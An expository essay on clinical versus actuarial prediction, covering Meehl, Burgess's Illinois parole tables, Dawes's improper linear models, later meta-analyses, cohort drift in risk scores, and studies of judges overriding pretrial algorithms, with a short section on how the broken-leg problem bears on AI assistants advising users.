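# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the broken-leg problem for AI judgments of people

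## Expert judgment and statistical rules

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a debate in psychology about how best to forecast what a person will do. The clinical side trusts an experienced professional who studies the case, while the actuarial side trusts a fixed formula derived from the records of earlier people. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the debate its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that the formula usually does as well as the professional or better, and most later research supports this conclusion. Meehl also allowed for exceptions, the best known being a man with a broken leg, whose regular habits no longer reliably predict what he will do that evening. Both the conclusion and the exceptions matter again now that people take advice about their own lives from AI systems.

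Parole illustrates both expert judgment and statistical rules. A parole board releases prisoners before their sentences end, on conditions, and so has to predict who will keep those conditions. In the late 1920s the chair of the Illinois board explained that its members looked at a man's education, health, habits, associates and conduct in prison, usually talked to him three or four times, and arrived at "the net collected judgment of the ten men" (quoted in Harcourt (2003), *From the Ne'er-do-well to the Criminal History Category*). This is expert judgment, a prediction that a person forms in the head from the facts of a case. Older texts call it "clinical". Experts may have a list of things to consider, but nothing fixes how the items add up. Minnesota's board had worked from such a list since 1911, and Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, complained that its items had no assigned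 weights.

A statistical rule is a fixed procedure, fitted to past outcomes, that turns recorded facts about a person into a prediction. Two clerks who apply the same rule to the same file get the same answer. The older word for this method is "actuarial", and Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, compared it to that of a life insurance statistician, who counts the deaths at each age and projects the rates forward. A rule that a computer can apply is not statistical unless it is based on how often things happened in the past. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit with an income threshold, which is mechanical but not statistical.

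### Collecting facts and combining them

Predicting what a person will do involves collecting facts about them and then combining those facts into a forecast. Meehl compared only ways of combining them. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) stress that "clinical" and "statistical" refer only to this second step, so a statistical prediction can still use human impressions. For example, an interviewer can rate a prisoner's attitude from one to five, and a formula can use the rating like any other number.

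Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. It combined thirty ratings, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman assigned the weights by judgment from earlier studies rather than calculating them from her sample. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had forecast the outcome correctly for 90 percent and the psychiatric staff for 52 percent. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. The scale used the sort of impressions that psychiatrists form every day, so the staff's trouble seems to have been in combining them.

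Impressions do not always improve predictions, though. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, parole interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects and their risk of future crime, and the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. According to Dawes and colleagues, none of the ratings predicted the failures (the highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A rule using three facts from the file reached 0.22, which is also weak. The interviewers' rating of a man's potential for assault correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of any new crime, but whether he had used heroin in the past correlated 0.45. A rule fitted to these outcomes could keep the assault rating if it improved the prediction and give the other ratings almost no weight.

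### Burgess's parole study

The first known comparison of the two methods followed a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor then appointed a commission of outside experts, including Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

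Burgess went through the files of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons and looked at 21 factors, among them the offense, the criminal record, age, and the kind of neighborhood a man came from. For each factor, a man got one point if his group violated parole less often than the prison's average. At Joliet prison, 28.4 percent of all parolees violated parole, compared with 12.2 percent of those with a record of regular work and 44.4 percent of those with no work record. A regular worker therefore got one point for that factor, and a man with no work record got none. Burgess then added up the points, so every factor counted equally. Of the 68 Joliet men with sixteen points or more, one violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

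He then compared the scores with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The comparison requires a cutoff score at which the rule stops forecasting success, and accounts of the study disagree about how well the rule did because they use different cutoffs. Recht uses ten points. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's figures, which match a cutoff of seven points in the table that Schuessler reprinted.

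| Forecaster | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Rule, success at 10 points or more | 86% | 51% |
| Rule, success at 7 points or more | 76% | 69% |

With the cutoff at ten, the rule equals or beats both psychiatrists on both successes and violations. With the cutoff at seven, the psychiatrists do better on successes but much worse on violations. The higher cutoff marks 397 of the 1,000 Joliet men as likely violators, and the lower one marks only 110. The choice between them depends on whether it is worse to hold a man who would behave or to release one who would not.

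The psychiatrists had an advantage because they could answer "doubtful", while the rule had to classify everybody. Burgess did not report how often they gave that answer. The rule had an advantage too, because Burgess tested it on the same men whose records he had used to build it, so Meehl called the result "postdiction". Grove and Meehl think this overlap matters little because there were so many cases and Burgess did not try to tune the weights, and they are probably right about such a crude tally.

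The quality of the recorded facts is a more serious worry, because a rule consistently adds up whatever people write in the file, including their prejudices. One of Burgess's factors was "social type", with classes such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Vold objected that one man could be several of these at once and that nobody else would sort a thousand files the way Burgess had. In the rates Harcourt reprints, hobos violated parole in 70.5 percent of cases at Joliet and 14.3 percent at Pontiac, so the same label would lose a man a point in one prison and earn him one in the other. Either some of these groups were tiny or the word meant different things in different files. Stevenson and Cox add that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society and that his private notes sorted neighborhoods partly by race.

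### Judging a forecaster

The percentages in the table mean little without the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. Since 28.4 percent of Joliet parolees violated, someone could have forecast success for every man without reading any files and been right about 72 percent of the time. The first psychiatrist's 85 percent looks less impressive by comparison. When he forecast a violation, he was right in 30 percent of cases, hardly more often than if he had picked men at random.

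The psychiatrists were easy to beat at forecasting parole, and the rule itself was only a little more accurate than a blanket forecast. Its average accuracy over all 1,000 Joliet men was about 76 percent with the line at seven and about 72 percent with the line at ten. The line at ten makes the rule look best against the psychiatrists, but it gives nearly the same accuracy as the blanket forecast. Schuessler reports that 22 later tables cut the errors of a blanket forecast by only 16 percent on average.

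Reducing a score to a yes or no also makes it much less useful. Burgess wanted the board to see the probabilities themselves, so that parole officers could spend their time on the men likely to need it. That use requires calibration, meaning that things given a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. A rule can rank people correctly and still be badly calibrated. Illinois drew up a new table in 1938 from earlier parolees. A researcher named Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that they violated parole less often than the table implied, by about 13 percent on average. Conditions had changed since the table was made. Another researcher, Ohlin, later found a way to correct the table every year using the newest outcomes.

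### What Meehl asked

Meehl limited his question in ways that people who cite his answer often forget. According to Recht, the question covers only decisions with a small number of possible outcomes, such as violating parole or not. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. A parole table, for example, can't be used to work out what might help a particular man stay out of prison.

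The expert and the rule must also work from the same fixed set of recorded facts. In practice, experts have often had more. Dawes and colleagues explain that this spoils the comparison only when the expert wins, because nobody can then tell whether the expert combined the facts better or had better facts, which the rule might have used just as well. If the expert loses despite the extra facts, the result is stronger evidence for the rule.

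Finally, success counts over many cases. The psychologist Gordon Allport attacked this idea in 1942. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. He will or he won't, and the causes lie in his own life. The British epidemiologist Bradford Hill had an answer to objections of this kind in medicine: if every patient is unique, then a doctor's past patients are no guide either, and experience is worth nothing. Hill's reply seems to me*

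et* the practical point, since a board has to decide with what it has. But it leaves Allport right that the causes of one man's conduct may not be in the file. Burgess had claimed no more than that: his predictions "would not be absolute in any given case" but would hold on average over many. Recht argues that counting over many cases all but settles the contest in advance, because a rule fitted to past frequencies aims at exactly what the judge will count.

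### Private information and the AI adviser

Private information means facts that a person knows but that are missing from the input to the rule or AI. Prisoners should have plenty of it about one another, and in 1934 Ferris Laune, the actuary at Joliet, asked several of them for their hunches about 150 men they knew. By 1950, the hunches about 110 of these men could be checked. Schuessler reports that they did slightly worse than Burgess's score, and that neither did much better than the base rate. Knowing the men well evidently did not make the prisoners good forecasters, but the study did not test whether combining the hunches with the score would have worked better than either alone.

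Illinois began using Burgess's method in the early 1930s. Actuaries calculated each man's chances on parole and wrote a report for the board. The board still made the decision, and could go against the prediction because its members might know something the formula left out.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to leave a steady job and retrain as a nurse. On average, the assistant judges such questions better than its users do, and it advises staying. The user wants to leave anyway. The assistant is in the same position as the formula because it works from its input, while the user knows facts that were not recorded there. For example, the employer may be about to close the office.

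Burgess's 1928 rule could not use a fact outside its 21 factors until somebody added a column and collected outcomes for it, whereas an AI assistant can read a reason when the user gives one. Recht notes that language models can already process detailed patient records, so the range of machine-readable facts keeps growing. If the user mentions the closing office, the assistant can use that fact and change its advice. But people leave things out because they are embarrassed, in a hurry, or unable to put into words what bothers them. The assistant may then have little information beyond the wish itself.

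The user's position is also closer to that of the prisoner, whose own forecast was not part of Burgess's comparison, than to that of a psychiatrist or board member. The assistant usually has no record of the user's past predictions from which to judge how reliable the user is. "I want to leave" is also partly a statement about what the user values, and a good forecasting record gives the assistant no special authority on that. The assistant has to work out whether the user knows something missing from its input or is making the kind of mistake that explains why the assistant predicts better than its users on average.

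## Why statistical rules usually match or beat experts

### What the reviews counted

In 1957, Meehl counted 27 studies that compared experts with statistical rules. The rules were clearly more accurate in 17, the two methods did about equally well in 10, and the experts were more accurate in none. The count doesn't show how much more accurate the rules were, or whether the difference was large enough to matter.

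The best-known later review set a minimum size for a win. The psychologist William Grove and four colleagues searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods on health or human behavior, from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. They published this meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in 2000, and Grove and Meehl had already described how it worked. It covered 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. Each study counted once, by its median result, so that a study with dozens of comparisons could not swamp the others. To count as a clear win, the gap had to be about as large as that between an expert who is right 50 percent of the time and a rule that is right 60 percent of the time. (Recht puts the threshold at five percentage points, which is about half of what Grove and Meehl's own example implies.)

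By this standard, about 46 percent of the studies favored the rule, 48 percent were close, and 6 percent favored the expert. The result is less dramatic than its reputation suggests, since the rule had no notable advantage in accuracy in about half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the rule's favor anyway because it usually costs less. That makes sense for a hospital that has to sort thousands of patients, but the argument is weaker when the expert also does something else useful during the interview, such as explaining the options.

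The comparison also gave the experts an advantage. Grove's team left out studies in which each side had facts that the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the expert had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more information than the expert. In 1943, for example, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshman grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both numbers, several more tests, a personality inventory, notes from a preliminary interviewer and an eight-page form on which the student had listed things like hobbies and the magazines at home. They then interviewed the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's. One plausible explanation is that the extra material gave the counselors more reasons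 to rely less on the two facts that mattered most.

Eight studies did favor the expert. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find in them a field where experts excel, but the eight had nothing in common that they could find. They attributed the results to a mixture of chance and the experts' extra information. The extra information matters because it means experts may sometimes have known useful things that the rule did not.

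In 2006 the psychologist Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a narrower review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In the strictest sample of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were about 13 percent more accurate. Recht reports that 52 percent of these comparisons favored the rule, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favored the practitioner. The two reviews searched many of the same decades of psychology journals, so the second is only partly independent of the first.

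### Mixed results in medicine

Doctors have sometimes done better than these reviews suggest. The clearest case is in intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of forecasts made in the first 24 hours after admission and found that physicians were better than scoring systems at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive. It measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a forecast of death among patients who died by the odds among those who survived. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

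Physicians at the bedside can see things that no score records, and this may be the whole explanation. But they also decide on the treatment. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a waiter who expects some customers to tip poorly, serves them less attentively and then gets the small tips he expected. Likewise, a doctor who expects a patient to die may hold back treatment and so help to bring about the death. The 12 studies were observational, so they can't easily separate physicians' foresight from the effects of their treatment decisions.

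A broader systematic review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, compared clinicians with models that forecast the course of an illness. Discrimination means ranking the patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. Clinicians did this about as well as the models, and sometimes better, but 39 of the review's 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence. Some newer results strongly favor the models. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, which concerns very small newborns, the model scored 79 out of 100, while the clinicians' median score was 52 and their best was 60.

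### Choosing facts and adding them up

Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, thought experts were much better at choosing and recording facts than at combining them. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined the patients' biopsies, recorded several features, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a formula.

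Suppose an admissions committee is comparing an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to another with 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a higher score can make up for lower grades, but how much it should make up for depends on how widely each number varies among applicants and how well each has predicted success in the past. Few committee members know either, but a rule fitted to past outcomes gets its weights from this information.

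Fitting weights to outcomes explains less of a statistical rule's success than one might expect. Researchers have also fitted formulas to a judge's own forecasts, without using the actual outcomes, so that the weights estimate how much the judge relies on each fact. This "model of the judge" is usually more accurate than the judge. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using patients' scores on a personality test, and for 26 of them, the model was more accurate than the psychologist.

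The usual explanation is consistency. A person may give different forecasts for the same file because they are tired or because the previous file was unusually bad. The model applies the judge's general policy without this variation. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this explanation by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for each of several studies. They fixed only the direction in which each fact counted, so that good grades, for instance, always raised the forecast. The table gives the correlations between forecasts and outcomes in the four studies of people.

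| Outcome | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

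The random weights beat the judges in every row, and on average they did at least as well as the models of the judges in three of the four. The judges' own weights therefore seem to have added little accuracy. People needed to supply only the relevant facts and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Given those, most of the gain came from applying any sensible weights consistently.

Equal weights did better still. Equal weights work because the accuracy of a weighted sum changes very little as the weights move away from the best ones, a property Dawes calls a "flat maximum". For example, if X and Y are two unrelated facts, a formula that counts Y twice as heavily as X and one that does the reverse produce forecasts that correlate 0.80.

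Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample. Dawes reports that they need roughly 15 or 20 cases for every fact before they beat equal weights on new people. The table fits this advice fairly well. Fitted weights easily beat equal weights in the neurosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, but equal weights did better in the Illinois studies, which had 90 students and 10 facts. Grove and Meehl's review, however, found that weighted formulas worked best overall and that simple sums of raw scores did less well, perhaps partly because raw scores come on different scales. If someone adds a test score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4, the grades hardly affect the total. Dawes's method avoids this by first putting every fact on a common scale.

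Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The 0.19 correlation for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale, and with so few people it could easily have come out much higher or lower. All the students had also been admitted, so nobody knows how well the committee would have done at telling them from the applicants it rejected. The model of the judge has also apparently failed at least once. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right on 74 percent of the firms and their models on 72 percent. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, which had a few extreme values, and found that most of the models now beat the officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, was right about 80 percent of the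 time. Only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

If simple formulas do nearly as well as those with the best possible weights, more complex ones may have little to gain. For example, the systematic review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that these algorithms were no better than traditional risk scales. The algorithms classed as low risk more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide. Most of the studies in the review were of poor quality, but flaws in this kind of research more often exaggerate a new method's performance than understate it.

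### Why experience does not close the gap

Grove and Meehl found that neither training nor experience made much difference to how well experts did against statistical rules. Among the reasons Dawes suggests is that people remember striking exceptions, such as the student with a modest test score who went on to earn a doctorate. One memorable case can influence them more than a table summarizing hundreds, which leads them to neglect the base rate. A rule fitted to outcomes avoids this error because the base rate is built into the numbers it uses to make forecasts.

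Experts also get poor feedback. An admissions officer who picks a promising student sees that student do well and takes the credit, although the program itself may be the main reason for the student's success. The officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done there. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their forecasts about their own patients and check them later, which would make the wrong forecasts as easy to recall as the right ones.

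A rule can beat experts and still predict poorly. When Dawes argued for using a formula, a dean replied that its correlation with later success was only 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 percent of the variation among students, while one of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent. He also asked why anyone should assume that the other 84 percent was predictable. The students were all bright and about 20 years old, and much of what happened to them afterward was luck. The dean also had a point, because a forecast that leaves 84 percent of the variation unexplained will often be wrong about a particular student.

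### The best forecast for a group

Recht gives a mathematical reason why rules do well on average. Let x be the recorded facts about a person, y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and p the forecast probability. People with the same x form a group. Someone who sees only x can't tell the members of a group apart, and so has no grounds for giving them different forecasts. Let q be the share of the group for whom the event happens.

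The next step is to choose a way of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. When the event happens, the forecast costs (1 − p)². When it doesn't, the forecast costs p². The average cost over the group is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecast does not affect the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best forecast for every member of the group is the group's outcome rate. Recht shows that the same reasoning applies to other scores, and that once the score is fixed, the best forecast depends only on q.

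Suppose a large group of men on parole have identical files, and 75 percent of them will keep the conditions of their parole. A rule that gives every man a 0.75 chance has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. A parole officer thinks this rule is too crude. After meeting the men, he divides them into two halves and gives one half a 0.95 chance and the other a 0.55 chance. Whether this helps depends on how much the halves differ.

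| Forecasts | Actual success rates in the two halves | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for everyone | any that average 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.2275 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.85 and 0.65 | 0.1875 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.1475 |

If the officer has in effect divided the men at random, his distinctions are noise and make his forecasts worse than the rule's. If the halves differ as much as he says, he easily beats the rule. In the third row he ties with the rule, because the difference he noticed is real but only half as large as he believes. Had he said 0.85 and 0.65 instead, he would have scored 0.1775 and beaten the rule. So an expert can have information that the rule lacks and still lose to it through overconfidence.

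The choice of score also matters. If the officer only had to say yes or no, he would say yes for a man with a 0.95 chance and for a man with a 0.55 chance. The rule predicts yes for everybody, so his knowledge would make no difference to his accuracy. This may explain some of the ties in the reviews, since many studies reported only how often each side was right.

The Brier score also helps show whether a forecaster has any skill, because someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and a machine-learning model forecast whether patients' symptoms would go into remission. Both averaged 0.28, slightly worse than giving every patient even odds.

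### Does scoring by averages settle the contest in advance?

Recht relies on this derivation when he complains that counting results over many cases favors the rule in advance. He calls the effect "metrical determinism", because the choice of score determines what the best forecaster must do, and he describes the contest as a rigged game. He thinks Meehl favors the rule further by limiting the question to recorded facts and a short list of outcomes, since those are the conditions under which a machine can work.

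This criticism is partly right. The derivation shows that the best forecast is q, but it doesn't show that any actual rule produces q. Burgess's 21 parole factors, even if each could only be present or absent, would allow more than two million combinations, and he had 3,000 men, so nearly every combination would have contained one man or none. Real rules therefore rely on assumptions, such as that each factor adds the same amount whatever the others are. An expert could in principle guess the rates better than the rule does. The argument also doesn't apply to an expert who sees more than x, because for that expert the men in a group are no longer identical. The physicians in intensive care were scored on averages too, and they won, so the scoring alone can't explain why experts lost so many of the other contests. The inconsistency that Dawes measured explains much more of those losses.

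Recht has a stronger argument when he points out that averages leave things out. A family doctor or a judge may care about benefits that the outcome data do not record, and the person whose life is at stake cares more about their own result than about the average. Even a more accurate forecast of parole violations would not measure how much it matters to a prisoner to be near a dying parent.

Meehl foresaw the objection that some cases are special, and he accepted that a clinician might notice something that no table contains, such as the broken leg. But in the last paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes, he asks why anyone should believe a clinician who says that this case is different or that he feels surer this time. Meehl concludes that "always the actuary will have the final word," because the only way to check such a claim is to count how often the clinician was right when he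 made it. If he still did worse than the table on those occasions, people should ignore him.

An expert's confidence doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to when to overrule a statistical rule. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists forecast which of their patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63 percent of the time and a machine-learning model 67 percent of the time, a difference too small to be meaningful. Predicting that every patient would stop was right 49 percent of the time, so the therapists did have some predictive skill. But the study found no sign that they were more accurate when they felt more confident, or that they improved as they treated more patients. A therapist who overruled the model only when feeling sure would have had no good reason to expect better results.

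Meehl's test needs a record of past claims, and many people who object to a forecast have none. A man facing his first parole hearing, for example, has never predicted his own conduct on parole. Someone could still check how often men who make the same kind of claim turn out to be right. Until someone does, Meehl's argument gives no reason to believe the man, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

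### Rules that go out of date

A rule fitted to past outcomes forecasts well only if new people resemble those it was fitted to. The Illinois parole table of 1938 was already too pessimistic about men released a year or two later. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this problem can become. The researchers used records of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago, an older group born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger group born in the mid-1990s. They fitted models to the older group to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, using facts such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty. Then they applied the models to the younger group.

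For the older group, the forecasts matched the actual arrest rates almost exactly. For the younger group, the simplest model overstated the risk by about 89 percent. Only about 21 percent of the young people it gave a 40 percent chance of arrest were arrested. A model that used 35 facts about each person still overstated the risk by 56 percent. The overstatement appeared among Black, Latino and white participants, so it was separate from any racial bias in the models.

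The ranking of people changed as well. Montana and colleagues compared the quarter of the younger group that the old models rated riskiest with the quarter that newly fitted models rated riskiest. On average, only 53 percent of the people in one quarter were also in the other. An agency therefore can't repair an old rule just by lowering all its forecasts to match the new arrest rate, because the facts about a person no longer predict arrest in the same way.

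Technology companies deal with this by constantly refitting their models to new data. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although they lose accuracy within years. Experts have a similar problem, because their experience also comes from earlier people and they can't be retrained quickly. They may notice that conditions have changed before there are enough outcomes to correct the rule, but the Chicago study included no experts, so we can't tell from it whether they would have.

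The study suggests that people who disagree with a forecast about themselves can be right even if they know nothing unusual about their own lives. A young Chicagoan in 2015 who told a caseworker that the model overestimated his risk of arrest would, on average, have been right. He would only have needed to know that people his age were getting arrested less often than their older neighbors had been at the same age.

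## What happens when professionals override algorithms

To apply Meehl's test to experts who call a case special, researchers need a record of what the rule recommended and what the expert did instead. Courts, employers and child-protection agencies that use algorithms now keep such records. Economists have used them to study overrides, which are decisions that go against a rule's or an AI's recommendation.

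An override can be justified in three ways. Suppose an algorithm recommends keeping a man in jail until his trial. If the file lists an arrest that was really his brother's, a judge who releases him corrects a faulty input. If the file is accurate but omits that he entered drug treatment last week, the judge adds a missing fact. A judge may also accept the forecast and release him anyway because nobody else can look after his children. That override reflects a different aim, so it doesn't show that the judge forecasts better than the algorithm. Many other overrides are mistakes, and researchers often struggle to distinguish them from the justified ones and to tell the three justifications apart.

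### The outcomes nobody sees

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Researchers can later check whether a released defendant returned to court or was arrested again, but they can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this the selective label problem. Researchers can't solve it by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that nobody recorded.

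*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) is the most careful attempt to solve the problem. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16 percent. The judges saw the recommendation and could ignore it. They detained 12 percent of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

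The court assigned judges by shift, so which judge a defendant got was close to random. Some judges released just over 70 percent of defendants and others more than 95 percent. If a judge released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for the whole group, including people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and read off the value at a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for different cutoffs to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at any level of leniency.

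They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, a judge who released 80 percent of defendants was compared with a rule that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked people exactly as the algorithm did, but was more lenient, would tie with it. The comparison measures how well judges tell defendants apart, not how many they choose to release. Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

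### How the judges' overrides turned out

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

| Group released | Share of all defendants | Misconduct in the group |
|---|---|---|
| People the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Everyone (estimate) | 100% | 14.7% |
| People the algorithm would release (estimate) | about 84% | 13.8% |

Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, the judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent.

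The algorithm didn't predict misconduct very well either. If defendants were released at random, 14.7 percent would misbehave, the same rate as for defendants in general, and following the algorithm's recommendations lowers that rate by only about one percentage point. Roughly half of the judges' shortfall relative to the algorithm comes from doing worse than random release.

The table also implies that the people the judges jailed were less likely to misbehave than the people they released. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 misbehaved. Releasing all 100 would have led to about 15 cases of misconduct, so jailing the other 17 prevented only one or two, which implies that about 9 percent of them would have misbehaved. Changing the 14.7 percent estimate by one percentage point would change this figure by about six. The main result is more robust, since at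 least 87 percent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended their line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that.

Different aims are a less likely explanation here than in most settings, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Because judges might still have worried more about violence than about missed court dates, the researchers repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then with each offense weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, and with the cost weights 91 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74 percent of judges also did worse in every subgroup the researchers tried, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, so sympathy for one of these groups can't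 explain most of the shortfall. A judge who released parents for their children's sake could still look like a poor forecaster.

These results come from one city and one algorithm, and the results differed in another court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized trial of a risk score in a courtroom, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change how often they made mistakes. A later analysis of that court found that the algorithm alone made more errors than the judges alone, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved without it. Following the algorithm more strictly would have made those judges' decisions worse.

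### What the better judges did differently

Luck explains only part of the differences between the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues scored each judge separately on earlier and later cases, and the two sets of scores correlated 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. They also divided the judges into a better and a weaker group. The better group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so it is larger than the 10 percent who beat the algorithm, and some of its members probably did worse. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, while experience, political party and a law degree did not predict skill. As a group, the better judges had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the weaker judges had 3.5 points more.

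Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers then used those facts to build a model of each group's decisions, much like the "model of the judge" that usually beat the judge in the studies Dawes described. The model of the weaker judges did better than the judges themselves, as we would expect if their departures from their own habits were mostly noise. But the better judges outperformed their model, so something it left out was helping them. This is the study's best evidence that some overrides are based on private information.

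That information is harder to identify. The judges had a report on each defendant with details that the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people whom a court officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though both of these predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race. With so few judges, these survey differences are barely distinguishable from chance.

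However, adding the reports' contents to the model of the better judges explained almost none of their 1.5-point advantage. These judges made most of their decisions before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so it's unclear what other information they had. They may have noticed subtleties in the reports that the researchers' categories didn't capture.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from foresight. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these measures work, they changed what defendants did after release, just as a doctor's treatment can affect whether the doctor's forecast comes true. The weaker judges relied more on cash bail, where release depends partly on whether the defendant can find the money. They did especially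 badly in cash bail cases.

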